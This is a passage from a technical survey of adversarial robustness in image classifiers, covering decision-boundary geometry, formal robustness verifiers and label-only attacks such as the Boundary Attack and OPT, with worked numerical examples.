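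Fawzi and colleagues tested the rule on four networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with 1,000 random samples for each network. They divided the measured distance in a random subspace by the predicted distance, r√(d/m), so 1 means perfect agreement. For subspaces from a quarter to a hundredth of the full dimension, the averages were between 1.00 and 1.10. Individual results varied more, and their standard deviation reached 0.34 for the smallest subspaces on MNIST.

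The agreement is impressive, but the test didn't cover single directions. Its smallest subspaces had a hundredth as many dimensions as the input space. Both distances also came from a search similar to DeepFool, so each is an upper bound and their ratio could be too high or too low. Since κ is hard to compute in high dimensions, the team drew two-dimensional sections of the boundary instead. The boundary looked nearly flat except where the boundaries of different classes meet. The theory allows these corners because it limits only the curvature of the boundary between each pair of classes.

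### Subspaces chosen for their content

A random subspace mixes coarse and fine image patterns, which hides any differences between them. In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (2020), Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured the distance to the boundary within chosen subspaces, using a version of DeepFool restricted to them.

The first experiment used artificial data in 100 dimensions. One direction separated the two classes, and the other 99 held only noise. In a network with ten hidden layers, the median distance to the boundary was 2.5 along the separating direction and 12.4 in the 99-dimensional space perpendicular to it. It was 27.9 in a random three-dimensional subspace, and 102 in a three-dimensional subspace perpendicular to the separating direction. The network's boundary lay almost entirely across the one direction that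 carried information about the class.

For images, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues used the discrete cosine transform, which writes an image as a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies are broad changes in brightness, and high frequencies are fine detail. On MNIST and ImageNet, the boundary was close in low-frequency subspaces and far in high-frequency ones. On CIFAR-10, the distance varied less across frequencies.

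To test whether this pattern comes from the network's architecture or from the data, the researchers swapped the low and high frequencies in every image and trained new networks. On MNIST and ImageNet, the distances largely swapped too. In another test, they removed the high frequencies from the CIFAR-10 training images, and the boundary moved far away in the high-frequency subspaces. That network lost only about 3 percentage points of accuracy on the original test images, whereas a network trained on the original images labelled only 27.45% of the filtered images correctly. The experiments are persuasive because they change the data but not the architecture. However, the distances may refer to impossible images, since the searches ignored the limits on pixel values.

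Adversarial training increased the distance to the boundary most at high frequencies on all three datasets. On CIFAR-10, the perturbations used in training were almost entirely low-frequency, so the boundary moved most in directions that training had barely used. A single minimum distance cannot show this.

Mouton, Theunissen and Davel (2023), in *Input margins can predict generalization too*, asked whether distances to the boundary in selected directions predict how well a network classifies new images. They tested this on a public collection of 550 trained networks, divided into eight tasks. For each network, they averaged the distance over up to 5,000 correctly classified training images. They allowed perturbations only along the first three to eight principal components, the directions in which the training images vary most.

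They then ranked the networks in each task by average distance and by test accuracy, and compared the rankings with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if the rankings agree on every pair of networks and −1 if they disagree on every pair. With perturbations in any direction, the correlation averaged only 0.24 and was negative in two tasks. With perturbations along the principal components, it averaged 0.66. In one CIFAR-10 task it rose from 0.03 to 0.80.

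The restriction helped in seven of the eight tasks, but in the eighth the correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.23. Network depth also interfered, since in the CIFAR-10 task the relation between distance and accuracy differed between networks with two convolutional layers and those with six.

Mouton and colleagues also measured distances along later groups of ten components. In one task, the boundary was much closer along these than along the first ten, but the distances predicted accuracy less well. An unrestricted search tends to find these nearby parts of the boundary, which would explain why the ordinary minimum distance predicts performance on new images so poorly. This does not make the minimum distance a worse measure of robustness, because robustness and test accuracy are different quantities.

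### How wide a cone must be

Olivier and Raj (2023), in *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?*, proposed adversarial sparsity, a measure of how rare label-changing directions are. The name does not refer to the number of changed pixels. For ℓ2, they fix a perturbation length ε, pick a random direction, and widen a cone around it until the cone contains a label-changing perturbation of that length. Adversarial sparsity is the angle of the cone, averaged over many random directions, so a larger angle means a more robust classifier.

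To find the angle, they ran PGD with an extra projection that kept the perturbation inside the cone, and adjusted the angle by binary search. They used 100 directions for each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, with ε = 0.5. An undefended network had an average angle of 0.180 radians (about 10 degrees). Adversarially trained networks had averages between 0.515 and 0.590 radians (30 to 34 degrees). PGD can miss a label-changing perturbation, so each measured angle may be too large.

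If the boundary is flat, the angle depends almost entirely on the minimum distance r. The label-changing perturbations of length ε fill a cone of half-angle arccos(r/ε) around the shortest perturbation. In 3,072 dimensions, a random direction is almost exactly 90 degrees from that cone's axis, so the cone around the random direction must open to about 90° − arccos(r/ε), or arcsin(r/ε), to reach it. An angle of 0.180 radians would correspond to a minimum distance of 0.09, and one of 0.55 radians to a minimum distance of 0.26. Both distances are plausible for these networks.

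The spread of the angles is also consistent with a flat boundary. If the boundary is flat, the angle for one image should vary between random directions with a standard deviation of 1/√d, or 0.018. Olivier and Raj report standard deviations below 0.022. The minimum distance may therefore already contain much of the information in their ℓ2 measure. They argue that a classifier can combine a very small minimum distance with high adversarial sparsity at larger lengths, but that requires a boundary that is far from flat. Comparing both measures on the same images would show how often this happens.

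For ℓ∞, the search starts from a random pattern in which every colour value changes by +ε or −ε. It then frees the values in random order until some setting of the freed values changes the label. The measure is the average number of values, out of 3,072, that it has to free.

This measure ranks networks very differently from robust accuracy, the share of images a network classifies correctly under attack. A ResNet-18 with standard adversarial training had a robust accuracy of 47.2% and needed 277 free values, the most of any network tested. The network with the highest robust accuracy, 65.8%, needed only 202, the fewest of any adversarially trained network. In ℓ2, one ResNet-18 had a robust accuracy of 67.3% and an angle of 0.553, while another with a newer training method had a robust accuracy of 76.2% and an angle of 0.515.

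Olivier and Raj average only over images that the attack can still break, so these reversals don't show that the more accurate networks have more label-changing perturbations around a typical image. A more accurate network withstands the attack on more images, and they suggest that the images it gains are mainly those around which few perturbations had succeeded. Its average would then cover only the harder images that remain. A fair comparison would use the same images for both networks.

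The measure is easier to interpret when robust accuracy is zero for every network, because then almost all images are included in the average. Compressing each input as a JPEG file before classification raised the ℓ∞ figure from 56.8 to 80.9, and smoothing the image raised it to 77.7. Neither method raised the ℓ2 angle. RICAP, a training method that pastes together parts of different images, raised the ℓ∞ figure to 105 and the ℓ2 angle to 0.272. All of these networks had the same robust accuracy as the undefended one.

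But a larger figure doesn't always mean that fewer perturbations change the label. Olivier and Raj describe a classifier that changes its label whenever a perturbation brightens one particular pixel. If that pixel is treated as a single input value, half of all sign patterns would change the label immediately, and the other half would need an average of about 1,537 free values before the search reached that pixel. The overall average would be about 768, far above the figure for any network they tested.

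### Fifty directions around each image

In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) looked for many close boundary crossings around the same image. They first searched for the shortest perturbation that changed the label, then repeatedly searched for the shortest one at right angles to all those already found. This gave 50 directions for each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from every class. They compared natural training, which uses unaltered images, with adversarial training at an ℓ2 length of 0.5.

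The table shows how many images out of 100 had a perturbation in a given direction of at most the stated length. The counts follow from accuracies that Paiton and colleagues published for one network of each kind.

| Training | ℓ2 length | 1st direction | 2nd | 5th | 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 0.1 | 46 | 34 | 17 | 12 |
| Natural | 0.25 | 98 | 95 | 92 | 89 |
| Adversarial | 0.5 | 28 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
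| Adversarial | 1 | 60 | 40 | 28 | 19 |
| Adversarial | 2 | 97 | 94 | 85 | 81 |

In the paper's results, adversarial training moved the boundary several times farther away, although the abstract suggests that the distances shrink. A perturbation of length 0.5 changed the adversarially trained network's label for 28 images in the first direction but only 7 in the second. For many images, then, the shortest perturbation that changed the label was noticeably shorter than any at right angles to it.

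A single flat boundary could not produce these results if the search were exact. The first direction would be perpendicular to the boundary, and all the others would run parallel to it and never cross it. CIFAR-10 has nine other classes, so nine flat boundaries could account for at most nine directions. The search found 50 for every image, so the boundary bends, the search missed the exact minimum at some steps, or both.

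The good fit that Fawzi and colleagues found for random subspaces is consistent with this. Fifty directions are less than 2% of the 3,072 dimensions, and a random subspace overlaps very little with them, so strong curvature along them would barely affect the average. Paiton and colleagues found much more curvature within the subspaces from their search than within random ones. Adversarial training made the boundary flatter, and the training method affected the boundary's distance and curvature more than the architecture did.

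They also measured the distance to the boundary along directions that lie between the 50. In each subspace they drew 100 random combinations of its directions and located the boundary along each by binary search. The distance usually changed smoothly from one direction to the next, and it grew more and more slowly as they added dimensions. In a few cases the boundary was much farther away between two of the directions than along either.

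These sampled distances leave out every direction in which the boundary lay beyond the permitted pixel values, so they include only the shorter distances. As few as 40% of the directions remained for the naturally trained network, and 60% for the adversarially trained one. The problem was worse on MNIST, where most pixels are already black or white. In six-dimensional subspaces for the naturally trained network, 90% of the sampled directions met no boundary within the permitted range.

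Paiton and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples are not the isolated points that Szegedy and colleagues suggested in 2013. Their evidence supports this, since close crossings continue across whole subspaces. But the crossings can still be rare, because a connected region with 50 dimensions takes up almost none of a space with 3,072, and a random direction will almost never point into it.

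### One direction is enough for an adversary

An adversary needs only one perturbation that works, so if there is one of length 0.1, the classifier fails at that length, however far away the boundary is in all other directions. On this view, measuring those directions can even mislead, because average distances to the boundary can increase while the classifier remains just as easy to break.

Olivier and Raj answer by imagining a defence that removes 99% of the label-changing perturbations around every image. Its robust accuracy would be zero, as with no defence. It could still help in practice, where perturbations are harder to produce than in a laboratory, or when combined with another defence that removes the remaining 1%. Even so, they conclude that accuracy should probably remain the main measure for comparing strong defences.

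Rarity matters most directly for random noise, because it isn't directed at the boundary. If a flat boundary is 0.15 from a CIFAR-10 image, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 in each colour value is about 18 times as long as the shortest perturbation, but it would change the label only about once in 740 draws. This calculation needs only the minimum distance when the boundary is flat, but when it is curved, one has to measure other directions as well.

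Because short perturbations that change the label are rare, a tester who sees only labels and tries random directions may need millions of attempts to find one. Knowing where to look greatly reduces that number. Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2022), in *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, analysed which subspaces are worth searching. A subspace's usefulness depends on how much of the gradient lies in it. If the subspace is perpendicular to the gradient of a linear classifier, no perturbation in it brings the input closer to the boundary. If gradients at different inputs point in similar directions, a subspace with very few dimensions can contain short perturbations for most inputs.

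This explains why some searches succeed even when confined to a small subspace. Dohmatob and colleagues cite one that changed as few as 1,665 of roughly 150,000 coordinates in ImageNet photographs and succeeded more than 98.6% of the time. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues attribute the efficiency of low-frequency searches to the short distances to the boundary they measured at low frequencies. Label-changing directions can therefore be rare among all directions but easy to find for a tester who can guess a good subspace. A measurement of how rare they are is useful only when reported with the set of directions from which the tester drew.

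## From 2017: checking found distances against the true minimum

An attack gives only an upper bound on the minimum distance. A lower bound requires a proof that no perturbation up to that size changes the label.

In the linear example with a margin of 10 and weights (3, 4), changes of at most ε per coordinate can lower the margin by at most 7ε. At ε = 1.4 the margin is still at least 0.2, so the label cannot change, but the perturbation (−1.43, −1.43) does change it. The ℓ∞ distance therefore lies between 1.4 and 1.43. For a neural network, anyone can check the upper bound by running the network once on the altered input, but no number of test runs can establish the lower bound, because it covers infinitely many inputs.

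*When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) defines the maximal safe radius as the largest ε for which every input within ε of x has the same label as x. This radius equals the minimum distance, apart from ties exactly on the boundary.

### Complete and incomplete verifiers

A verifier is a program that takes a network, an input x and a radius ε, and tries to prove that the label is the same throughout the ball of radius ε around x. It is sound if the label is constant throughout the ball whenever it reports a proof. A sound verifier is complete if, given enough time, it always returns either a proof or a perturbation that changes the label. An incomplete verifier may return "unknown".

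Most of this work concerns networks built from ReLUs, neurons that compute a weighted sum t and output max(t, 0). A ReLU is active when t is positive and inactive otherwise. If every neuron's state were fixed, the network would be linear and the proof would be easy. But n neurons can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states, and Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) explain in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* that the problem is NP-complete. Their solver, Reluplex, first identifies the neurons that cannot change state within the ball, which leaves fewer combinations to try.

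A network with one input s shows why incomplete verifiers fail and how a complete one recovers. Let its margin be

0.2 + ReLU(s + 0.5) − ReLU(s)

The first ReLU is never smaller than the second, so the margin is always at least 0.2 and the label never changes. Suppose a verifier has to prove this for s between −1 and 1. If it bounds each neuron separately, the first is at least 0 and the second at most 1, so it can only show that the margin is at least −0.8. Bound propagation, the usual incomplete method, gives a tighter bound by replacing each ReLU with a straight line above or below it. Here ReLU(s + 0.5) ≥ (s + 0.5)/2 and ReLU(s) ≤ (s + 1)/2. The terms in s cancel and the margin is at least −0.05, which is close to 0 but still too low to prove that the label never changes.

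Branch and bound splits the problem at s = 0. For positive s, both neurons are active and the margin is exactly 0.7. For negative s, the second neuron outputs 0 and the margin is at least 0.2. This proves both halves, but it takes two calculations instead of one, and a large network may need an enormous number of splits. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, combine many pairs of this kind into larger networks to find where current verifiers fail.

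### Bisection on the radius

Each call to a verifier checks whether any perturbation within a single given radius changes the label. Katz and colleagues noted that a tester can find the largest safe radius, to any desired precision, by binary search.

The search is valid because a larger ball contains every smaller one. A proof that no perturbation within radius ε changes the label also covers all smaller radii, and a label-changing perturbation inside one ball also lies inside all larger balls. As the radius grows, the result can therefore switch from safe to unsafe only once. A line search along a single ray lacks this guarantee because the ray can cross the decision boundary more than once.

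The search starts with an interval from 0 to the size of the perturbation that an attack found. The tester repeatedly calls the verifier at the interval's midpoint. A proof raises the lower end to the midpoint, and a counterexample lowers the upper end. If the attack found a perturbation of size 0.1 and the tester wants the distance to within 0.001, seven calls are enough, since six leave an interval of 0.1/64, or about 0.0016, and a seventh halves it to about 0.0008.

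If a call times out or an incomplete verifier returns "unknown", the tester can still try other radii, but part of the interval may stay unresolved. The largest proven radius is then a valid lower bound, though it may be far below the true distance.

Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, run calls for several radii in parallel and stop any that another result has made unnecessary. With three radii at a time, each round cuts the interval to a quarter, so four rounds can replace seven single calls. Troxell and colleagues instead skip the bisection and minimise the perturbation directly with a mixed-integer linear program, in which a binary variable represents the state of each ReLU. They solve it once for every competing class and keep the smallest result.

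### How far one attack was from the minimum

Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, used bisection to check the Carlini–Wagner attack. Their network had three layers of 24 neurons each and about 20,000 weights, and classified 97% of MNIST digits correctly. For each of ten images, they tried to change the label to each of the nine other digits, which made 90 searches. They ran these on an ordinary network and on an adversarially trained copy, in both ℓ∞ and ℓ1. They started each search at the distance the attack had found and used Reluplex to narrow the interval to 0.001.

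The next table covers only the searches that finished. Its last column is the average of the improvements in the individual searches. In the ℓ1 rows, this average is much larger than the gap between the two means, which is about 11% for the ordinary network and 1% for the adversarially trained one.

| Network and norm | Searches finished | Mean distance, attack | Mean true minimum | Mean improvement |
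|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, ℓ∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary, ℓ1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

The average gap was small, at 12%, but in many cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% below the attack's distance because gradient descent had settled in a local minimum. The attack converged to the true solution when Carlini and colleagues started it a small step in that direction, but random starting steps helped little. The failures also clustered by image. For one image of a 9, the attack missed the true minimum by 21% to 47% across the targets, so running it against more targets would not have revealed the problem.

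The finished searches were also a biased sample. On the ordinary network, the attack's ℓ∞ distances averaged 0.042 in the 38 finished searches and 0.063 in all 90. Reluplex mostly finished where the boundary was close, and the gap between the attack's distance and the true minimum is unknown for the rest.

To assess adversarial training, Carlini and colleagues compared the 35 cases that finished on both networks. The mean minimum ℓ∞ distance rose from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. (The paper also calls this a 423% increase, but 0.165 is 423% of 0.039, so the increase is 323%.) In 7 of the 35 cases the boundary moved closer, by 12.8% on average. The attack alone would have given almost the same overall factor, 4.3 (0.18/0.042), because it overestimated both networks' distances by similar proportions. This gives some support to comparisons that rest on upper bounds, though only for one attack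 and one very small architecture.

The proofs hold against any future attack, but only for these inputs and these two networks. Carlini and colleagues suggest that a defence that fails on a large dataset will probably also fail on a small one, where a verifier can expose the failure. They do not claim that success on a small network guarantees success on a large one.

### CLEVER and other estimates

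A cheaper lower bound comes from the gradient. Over a ball of radius R, let L be the largest gradient of the margin, measured in the dual norm. The margin cannot fall by more than L per unit of distance, so the label is safe up to

the smaller of R and margin / L

With several classes, the tester computes this bound for each competing class and takes the smallest. In the linear example, L is 5 for ℓ2 and the bound is 10/5 = 2, which is the exact distance. For the curved boundary on which DeepFool found 2.32, the best choice of R gives a lower bound of 1.41, while the true distance is 2.21. This bound is loose because it uses the steepest slope anywhere in the ball for the whole path to the boundary.

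Computing L exactly is hard for a deep network, so CLEVER, a method by Weng and colleagues, estimates it. The tester samples points in the ball, computes the gradient at each and uses extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to infer the largest gradient from the largest ones in the sample. An estimated maximum cannot provide a formal guarantee, though Bosman and colleagues describe that as the method's purpose. If the true maximum is larger than the estimate, the reported "lower bound" can exceed the minimum distance.

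The main criticism of CLEVER is that gradient masking makes its estimates wrong. Masking makes gradients small or useless without moving the boundary much. Suppose the linear classifier first rounds each input value to the nearest 0.01. Its margin becomes a step function, with a gradient of zero everywhere except at the jumps. Random samples almost never land on a jump, so the estimate of L is zero and the estimated safe radius is limited only by the radius of the ball the tester sampled, even though the boundary is still about 2 away.

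The theory behind the method requires a finite L, which a staircase with abrupt steps doesn't have. But a staircase with steep, smooth steps does have a finite L, and it causes the same trouble because nearly all the samples still land on the flat parts. Masking also defeats gradient attacks. This combination is dangerous because the attack finds no adversarial example and the estimate seems to confirm that there is none to find. A sound verifier avoids this error because it bounds the steps as well as the flat parts.

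*Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (2020) presents PROVERO, which uses sampling to bound the share of perturbations that change the label. That share can be tiny even when the minimum distance is short. PROVERO only needs to run the network and draw inputs from a chosen distribution, and it can give high-confidence results where exact verification is inconclusive.

### Robustness distributions

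Researchers usually summarize a verification experiment by the share of inputs proved robust at one chosen ε. Bosman and colleagues object that the right ε may be unknown in advance, and that two networks with the same share can differ greatly in how much larger a perturbation each input would tolerate. They compute each input's largest safe radius, which they call its critical ε, and study how these values are distributed.

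They measured ℓ∞ distances for 12 fully connected MNIST networks that other verification studies had used. For 11 of them, the distances were consistent with a log-normal distribution, in which their logarithms follow a bell curve. This distribution has a long upper tail, so a few very robust images pull the mean above the median. An average distance, like the one Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reported for DeepFool, would then overstate the robustness of a typical image.

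*Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification* (2020) had suggested an ordinary normal distribution instead. Its approximate radii passed a normality test for 25 networks and failed it for 9. Passing such a test means only that the data did not rule out the distribution, so neither result establishes a general law. Bosman and colleagues also found that the log-normal distribution did not fit most of their adversarially trained networks.

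Their other findings depend less on the exact curve. Distances for training and test images did not differ significantly. Images far from the boundary in one network tended to be far from it in others, but some that were easy to perturb in one network needed a much larger perturbation in another. Bosman, Münz and colleagues found significant differences between the digit classes in most of the MNIST networks they examined, so a distribution pooled over all classes can hide a class that is less robust.

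### Ten networks that differ only in their seed

Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small residual networks on MNIST with the same settings but different random seeds, which determine chance elements of training such as the initial weights. They then tried to verify 100 test images per network, allowing five minutes per attempt. They used α,β-CROWN, a verifier that combines fast linear bounds with branch and bound and won the field's annual competition every year from 2021 to 2025.

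The networks' accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.007, the share of images with a proof averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. On photographs of the Martian surface, which the networks classified as showing frost or not, the largest standard deviation was 11.8 points.

The distances themselves probably vary much less than one would expect from the startling MNIST figure. The average share fell from 81.6% at a radius of 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008, so the proof failed for most images somewhere in that narrow range. If one network's safe radii are all 0.001 shorter than another's, a difference of about a seventh, its share at 0.007 can be far lower. Le and Cao's result is therefore also a reason to report distances instead of a share at one radius.

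Le and Cao compared the spread across seeds with the best improvements claimed in 11 papers on certified robustness, none of which reported confidence intervals. The improvements ranged from 2.04 to 9.85 points, all below the largest standard deviation on either dataset. This justifies asking for results from several seeds, but it doesn't show that the improvements were due to chance, because the study used ordinary training and one small architecture. Networks trained specifically for certification may vary less.

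Choosing the best seed is not a reliable remedy. When Le and Cao split the images into two halves, the networks' results on the two halves had a correlation of at least 0.966 on MNIST, so the differences there came from the networks, not the choice of images. On the Mars photographs, the correlation fell as low as 0.311. A proof for a particular trained network is still valid, but these findings limit what a researcher can conclude from it about the training method.

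### Proofs for a number of changed pixels

For ℓ0 distance, a verifier has to cover every set of pixels that could be changed. A 28 × 28 image has about 2.4 trillion sets of five pixels, and each pixel in a set may take any permitted value. *FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) avoids checking the sets one by one.

Their method, FocusBranch, first replaces the margin with a linear lower bound. It computes the most that each pixel could reduce this bound, then subtracts the five largest reductions. If the result is positive, this single calculation verifies all 2.4 trillion sets. If not, the method divides the sets into groups, such as those that include a particular pixel. That group still contains 15.5 billion sets, but one of the five subtracted reductions must now be that pixel's, even if it is small, which tightens the bound.

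When the bound fails for a group, the method splits that group further. It can fix another pixel, or require several of the changed pixels to come from a larger region and then cover that region with smaller overlapping ones. Before starting, it samples groups of different kinds to predict which splitting plan will be fastest. If the bound still fails when all five pixels are fixed, a mixed-integer program gives the exact answer for that set.

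Deng and colleagues tested 13 networks with limits of three to six pixels. They first ran an attack and dropped every image on which it succeeded within the limit. FocusBranch then proved 2,799 of the 3,189 remaining cases, including 99.8% of those at three pixels, 86.6% at five and 57% at six. At five pixels, FocusBranch proved 641 of 740 cases, while the strongest earlier verifier proved 375.

Because ℓ0 distances are whole numbers, the attack and the proof can together establish the exact minimum. On one MNIST network, FocusBranch proved that no change to three pixels could alter the label of 90 out of 100 images. The attack had changed the label of 18 of those 90 by altering four pixels, so the minimum distance for those 18 is exactly four.

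### Which networks are within reach

In 2017 Katz and colleagues could verify networks with several hundred neurons. Troxell and colleagues write that modern verifiers can handle millions of parameters, but that refers to single checks at a given radius. Measuring a distance takes several checks per input, some of them close to the boundary, where there is little margin. Bosman and colleagues found that complete verification took too much computation to give dependable distributions for their convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and on German traffic signs.

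For ℓ0, the largest network Deng and colleagues tested had 34,688 neurons. They tried only three-pixel changes on it and proved 8 of 9 cases, taking an average of about 13 minutes each. Verifying similar images together is faster, but not by orders of magnitude. In *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) used this method to make complete verification 2.3 times faster on average. In their best case, the total for a set of images fell from 24 hours to 6.

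Software errors also limit these checks. Computers round numbers, so a proof about exact arithmetic may not hold for the rounded network that runs. Le and Cao cite a benchmark for such errors on which 3% of the verifiers' results were wrong. Troxell and colleagues tested popular verifiers on networks whose robustness they had established by hand, and found several problems with numerical tolerances and one programming bug. The annual competition has no such set of known correct answers. It settles disagreements caused by numerical tolerances by majority vote, and it counts a case as robust when no verifier finds a counterexample.

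## 2018: searching over directions using predicted labels alone

Gradient attacks need the network's scores and complete verifiers need its weights, but a tester may see only the predicted labels. Such a tester could still try the Carlini–Wagner attack by replacing the scores with 1 for the predicted class and 0 for every other class. The loss would then be 1 wherever the classifier keeps its original label and 0 wherever the label changes.

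Cheng and colleagues point out that gradient methods cannot minimise this loss because it is a step function. It is flat on both sides of the step, so the objective's only slope comes from the norm, and following that slope shrinks the perturbation to zero. They instead minimise the ray distance g(θ), a real number that a tester can measure with label queries.

### The Boundary Attack

*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) had already introduced a label-only method for deep networks, the Boundary Attack, a random walk that starts far from x and moves closer. For an untargeted change, it starts from an image of random pixel values that the classifier labels differently from x. For a targeted change, it starts from any image that the classifier puts in the target class.

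Each step makes a random sideways move that keeps the distance to x the same, then a small move towards x. The walk accepts a move only if the new point's label still differs from that of x.

In the linear example with a margin of 10 and weights (3, 4), suppose the walk has reached the boundary at the perturbation (0, −2.5). A sideways move to (−0.1, −2.498) lowers the margin to −0.29, so the walk can then move towards x until the distance is 2.43. The opposite move, to (0.1, −2.498), raises the margin to 0.31 and restores the original label, so the walk rejects it. Near a flat boundary, about half of all sideways moves succeed. Brendel and colleagues therefore shorten the sideways moves when far fewer than half succeed and lengthen them otherwise. They adjust the length of the move towards x in a similar way and stop when it is close to zero.

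The Boundary Attack did surprisingly well for a method that uses only predicted labels. Brendel and colleagues published median squared changes per input value. Converted to ℓ2 lengths, the medians on MNIST were 1.68 for the Boundary Attack, 1.31 for Carlini–Wagner and 1.84 for DeepFool. On CIFAR-10 they were 0.13, 0.15 and 0.13, in the same order.

On ResNet-50, an ImageNet network, the Boundary Attack needed 1.2 million forward passes per image on average. Carlini–Wagner needed 16,000 forward and 16,000 backward passes, and DeepFool needed 44 passes in all. The Boundary Attack needed so many passes in large part because images have so many dimensions. An ImageNet photograph has about 150,000 input values, so a random sideways move typically covers only about 1/390 of its length in the most helpful direction.

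Label-only methods are also useful for measurement because gradient masking does not affect them. Brendel and colleagues ran the Boundary Attack on networks trained with defensive distillation, on which the fast gradient sign method failed completely. With distillation, the median distance rose from 1.68 to 1.81 on MNIST and from 0.13 to 0.20 on CIFAR-10. They call the distances fairly similar, which fits MNIST better than CIFAR-10, but both distilled networks were far less robust than the gradient attack's failure had suggested.

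Brendel and colleagues had also considered a line search along a random direction, but dismissed it because it produces perturbations orders of magnitude larger than those of other attacks. The flat-boundary calculation also gives large perturbations, with a median of about 82 times the minimum distance on CIFAR-10. Cheng and colleagues kept the line search and added a way to improve the direction, in a method now usually called OPT.

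### Measuring the distance along one ray

For the first direction, OPT tests points at equal steps along the ray until the label changes, then bisects the last step. In the linear example, the boundary is 2.5 away along (0, −1). With steps of 0.2, the first twelve points have the original label and the thirteenth, at 2.6, has a different one. Eight bisections then shrink the interval between 2.4 and 2.6 to less than 0.001, so the measurement takes 21 queries.

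If the first direction points from x to an image with another label, the label must change along the ray at or before that image. For a targeted search, the image must belong to the target class, since g is infinite along any ray that never reaches that class. *GuidedRay* separates the task of finding a direction with a finite distance from that of shortening the distance afterwards.

All later measurements start from the previous distance v, because the new direction differs only slightly from the last. If the label at v is still the original one, OPT moves outwards by 1% at a time until it changes. Otherwise, OPT moves inwards by 1% at a time until the original label returns. Bisection then locates the boundary between the last two distances. Suppose the direction turns from (0, −1) to (−0.005, −1). The boundary is now at 2.4907, so the label has changed at 2.5 but not at 2.475, which is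 1% closer. Five bisections are enough for a precision of 0.001, which makes seven queries in total.

### The gradient of the ray distance

To improve the direction, one needs to know how g changes as θ turns. Let v now stand for θ scaled to unit length, f for the score margin, and n for the gradient of f at the point where the ray meets the boundary. The margin there is zero:

f(x + g(θ)v) = 0

This remains true as θ turns, so the total change in f must be zero. Turning θ moves the boundary point in two ways, by changing the distance g(θ) and by changing v. Only the part of the change in θ that is perpendicular to v affects v, because lengthening θ leaves its orientation alone. Differentiating with respect to θ gives

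(n·v)∇g + (g(θ)/‖θ‖)(n − (n·v)v) = 0

and therefore

∇g = −(g(θ)/‖θ‖) · (n − (n·v)v) / (n·v)

The dot product n·v is the rate at which the margin changes along the ray, and n − (n·v)v is the part of n perpendicular to the ray.

At θ = (0, −1) in the linear example, g is 2.5, n is (3, 4) and n·v is −4. The perpendicular part of n is (3, 0), so

∇g = −2.5 · (3, 0)/(−4) = (1.875, 0)

To shorten the distance, the tester must therefore decrease the first coordinate of θ. A step of 0.4 times the gradient leads to (−0.75, −1), which points along the best direction, (−0.6, −0.8), where the distance is 2. A step of 2 times the gradient leads to (−3.75, −1), where the distance is 2.54, slightly longer than at the start. Cheng and colleagues avoid such steps with a backtracking line search, which tries different step sizes at each update. This uses extra queries but removes the need to tune the step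 size by hand.

The gradient is zero exactly when n has no component perpendicular to the ray, that is, when the perturbation meets the boundary at a right angle. If θ has unit length, the gradient's length is g(θ) tan φ, where φ is the angle between the ray and the perpendicular to the boundary. In the example, tan φ is 0.75, so the gradient's length is again 2.5 × 0.75 = 1.875.

The shortest perturbation to a smooth boundary meets it at a right angle, but longer perturbations can too. Suppose x is 1 away from the centre of a circle of radius 3, and the label changes outside the circle. The nearest point on the circle is 2 away, and the farthest is 4 away in the opposite direction. The rays from x to these two points both meet the circle at a right angle, so the gradient of g is zero for both directions.

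Ma and colleagues prove the gradient formula with the implicit function theorem, assuming that the margin is continuously differentiable, g(θ) is finite, and n·v is not zero. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) gives the matching rule that, for a flat boundary, the distance is proportional to the margin at x and inversely proportional to the direction's projection on the normal, the line perpendicular to the boundary.

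### Estimating the gradient from labels

A tester who sees only labels doesn't know n and so cannot use the formula. Cheng and colleagues estimate the gradient with a method called random gradient-free optimisation. They draw a random Gaussian vector u and compute

estimate = [(g(θ + βu) − g(θ))/β] · u

with β = 0.005. The fraction approximates the slope of g along u. If g is smooth, the average of this estimate over all u is close to the true gradient.

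For u = (−1, 0) in the linear example, the distance falls from 2.5 to 2.4907, and the estimate is (1.86, 0), close to the true value of (1.875, 0). For u = (0, 1), the new θ is (0, −0.995), which points the same way as before, so the distance stays at 2.5 and the estimate is zero. The usefulness of a single estimate therefore depends heavily on the vector u. Cheng and colleagues average the estimates from 20 vectors before each update.

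Twenty is still few when the dimension d is large. If g is smooth near θ, the cosine of the angle between the averaged estimate and the true gradient is typically about √(20/d). This is 0.08 on CIFAR-10, an angle of about 85 degrees, and about 0.01 on ImageNet, an angle of more than 89 degrees. Each update along such an estimate still tends to shorten the distance, but only a little.

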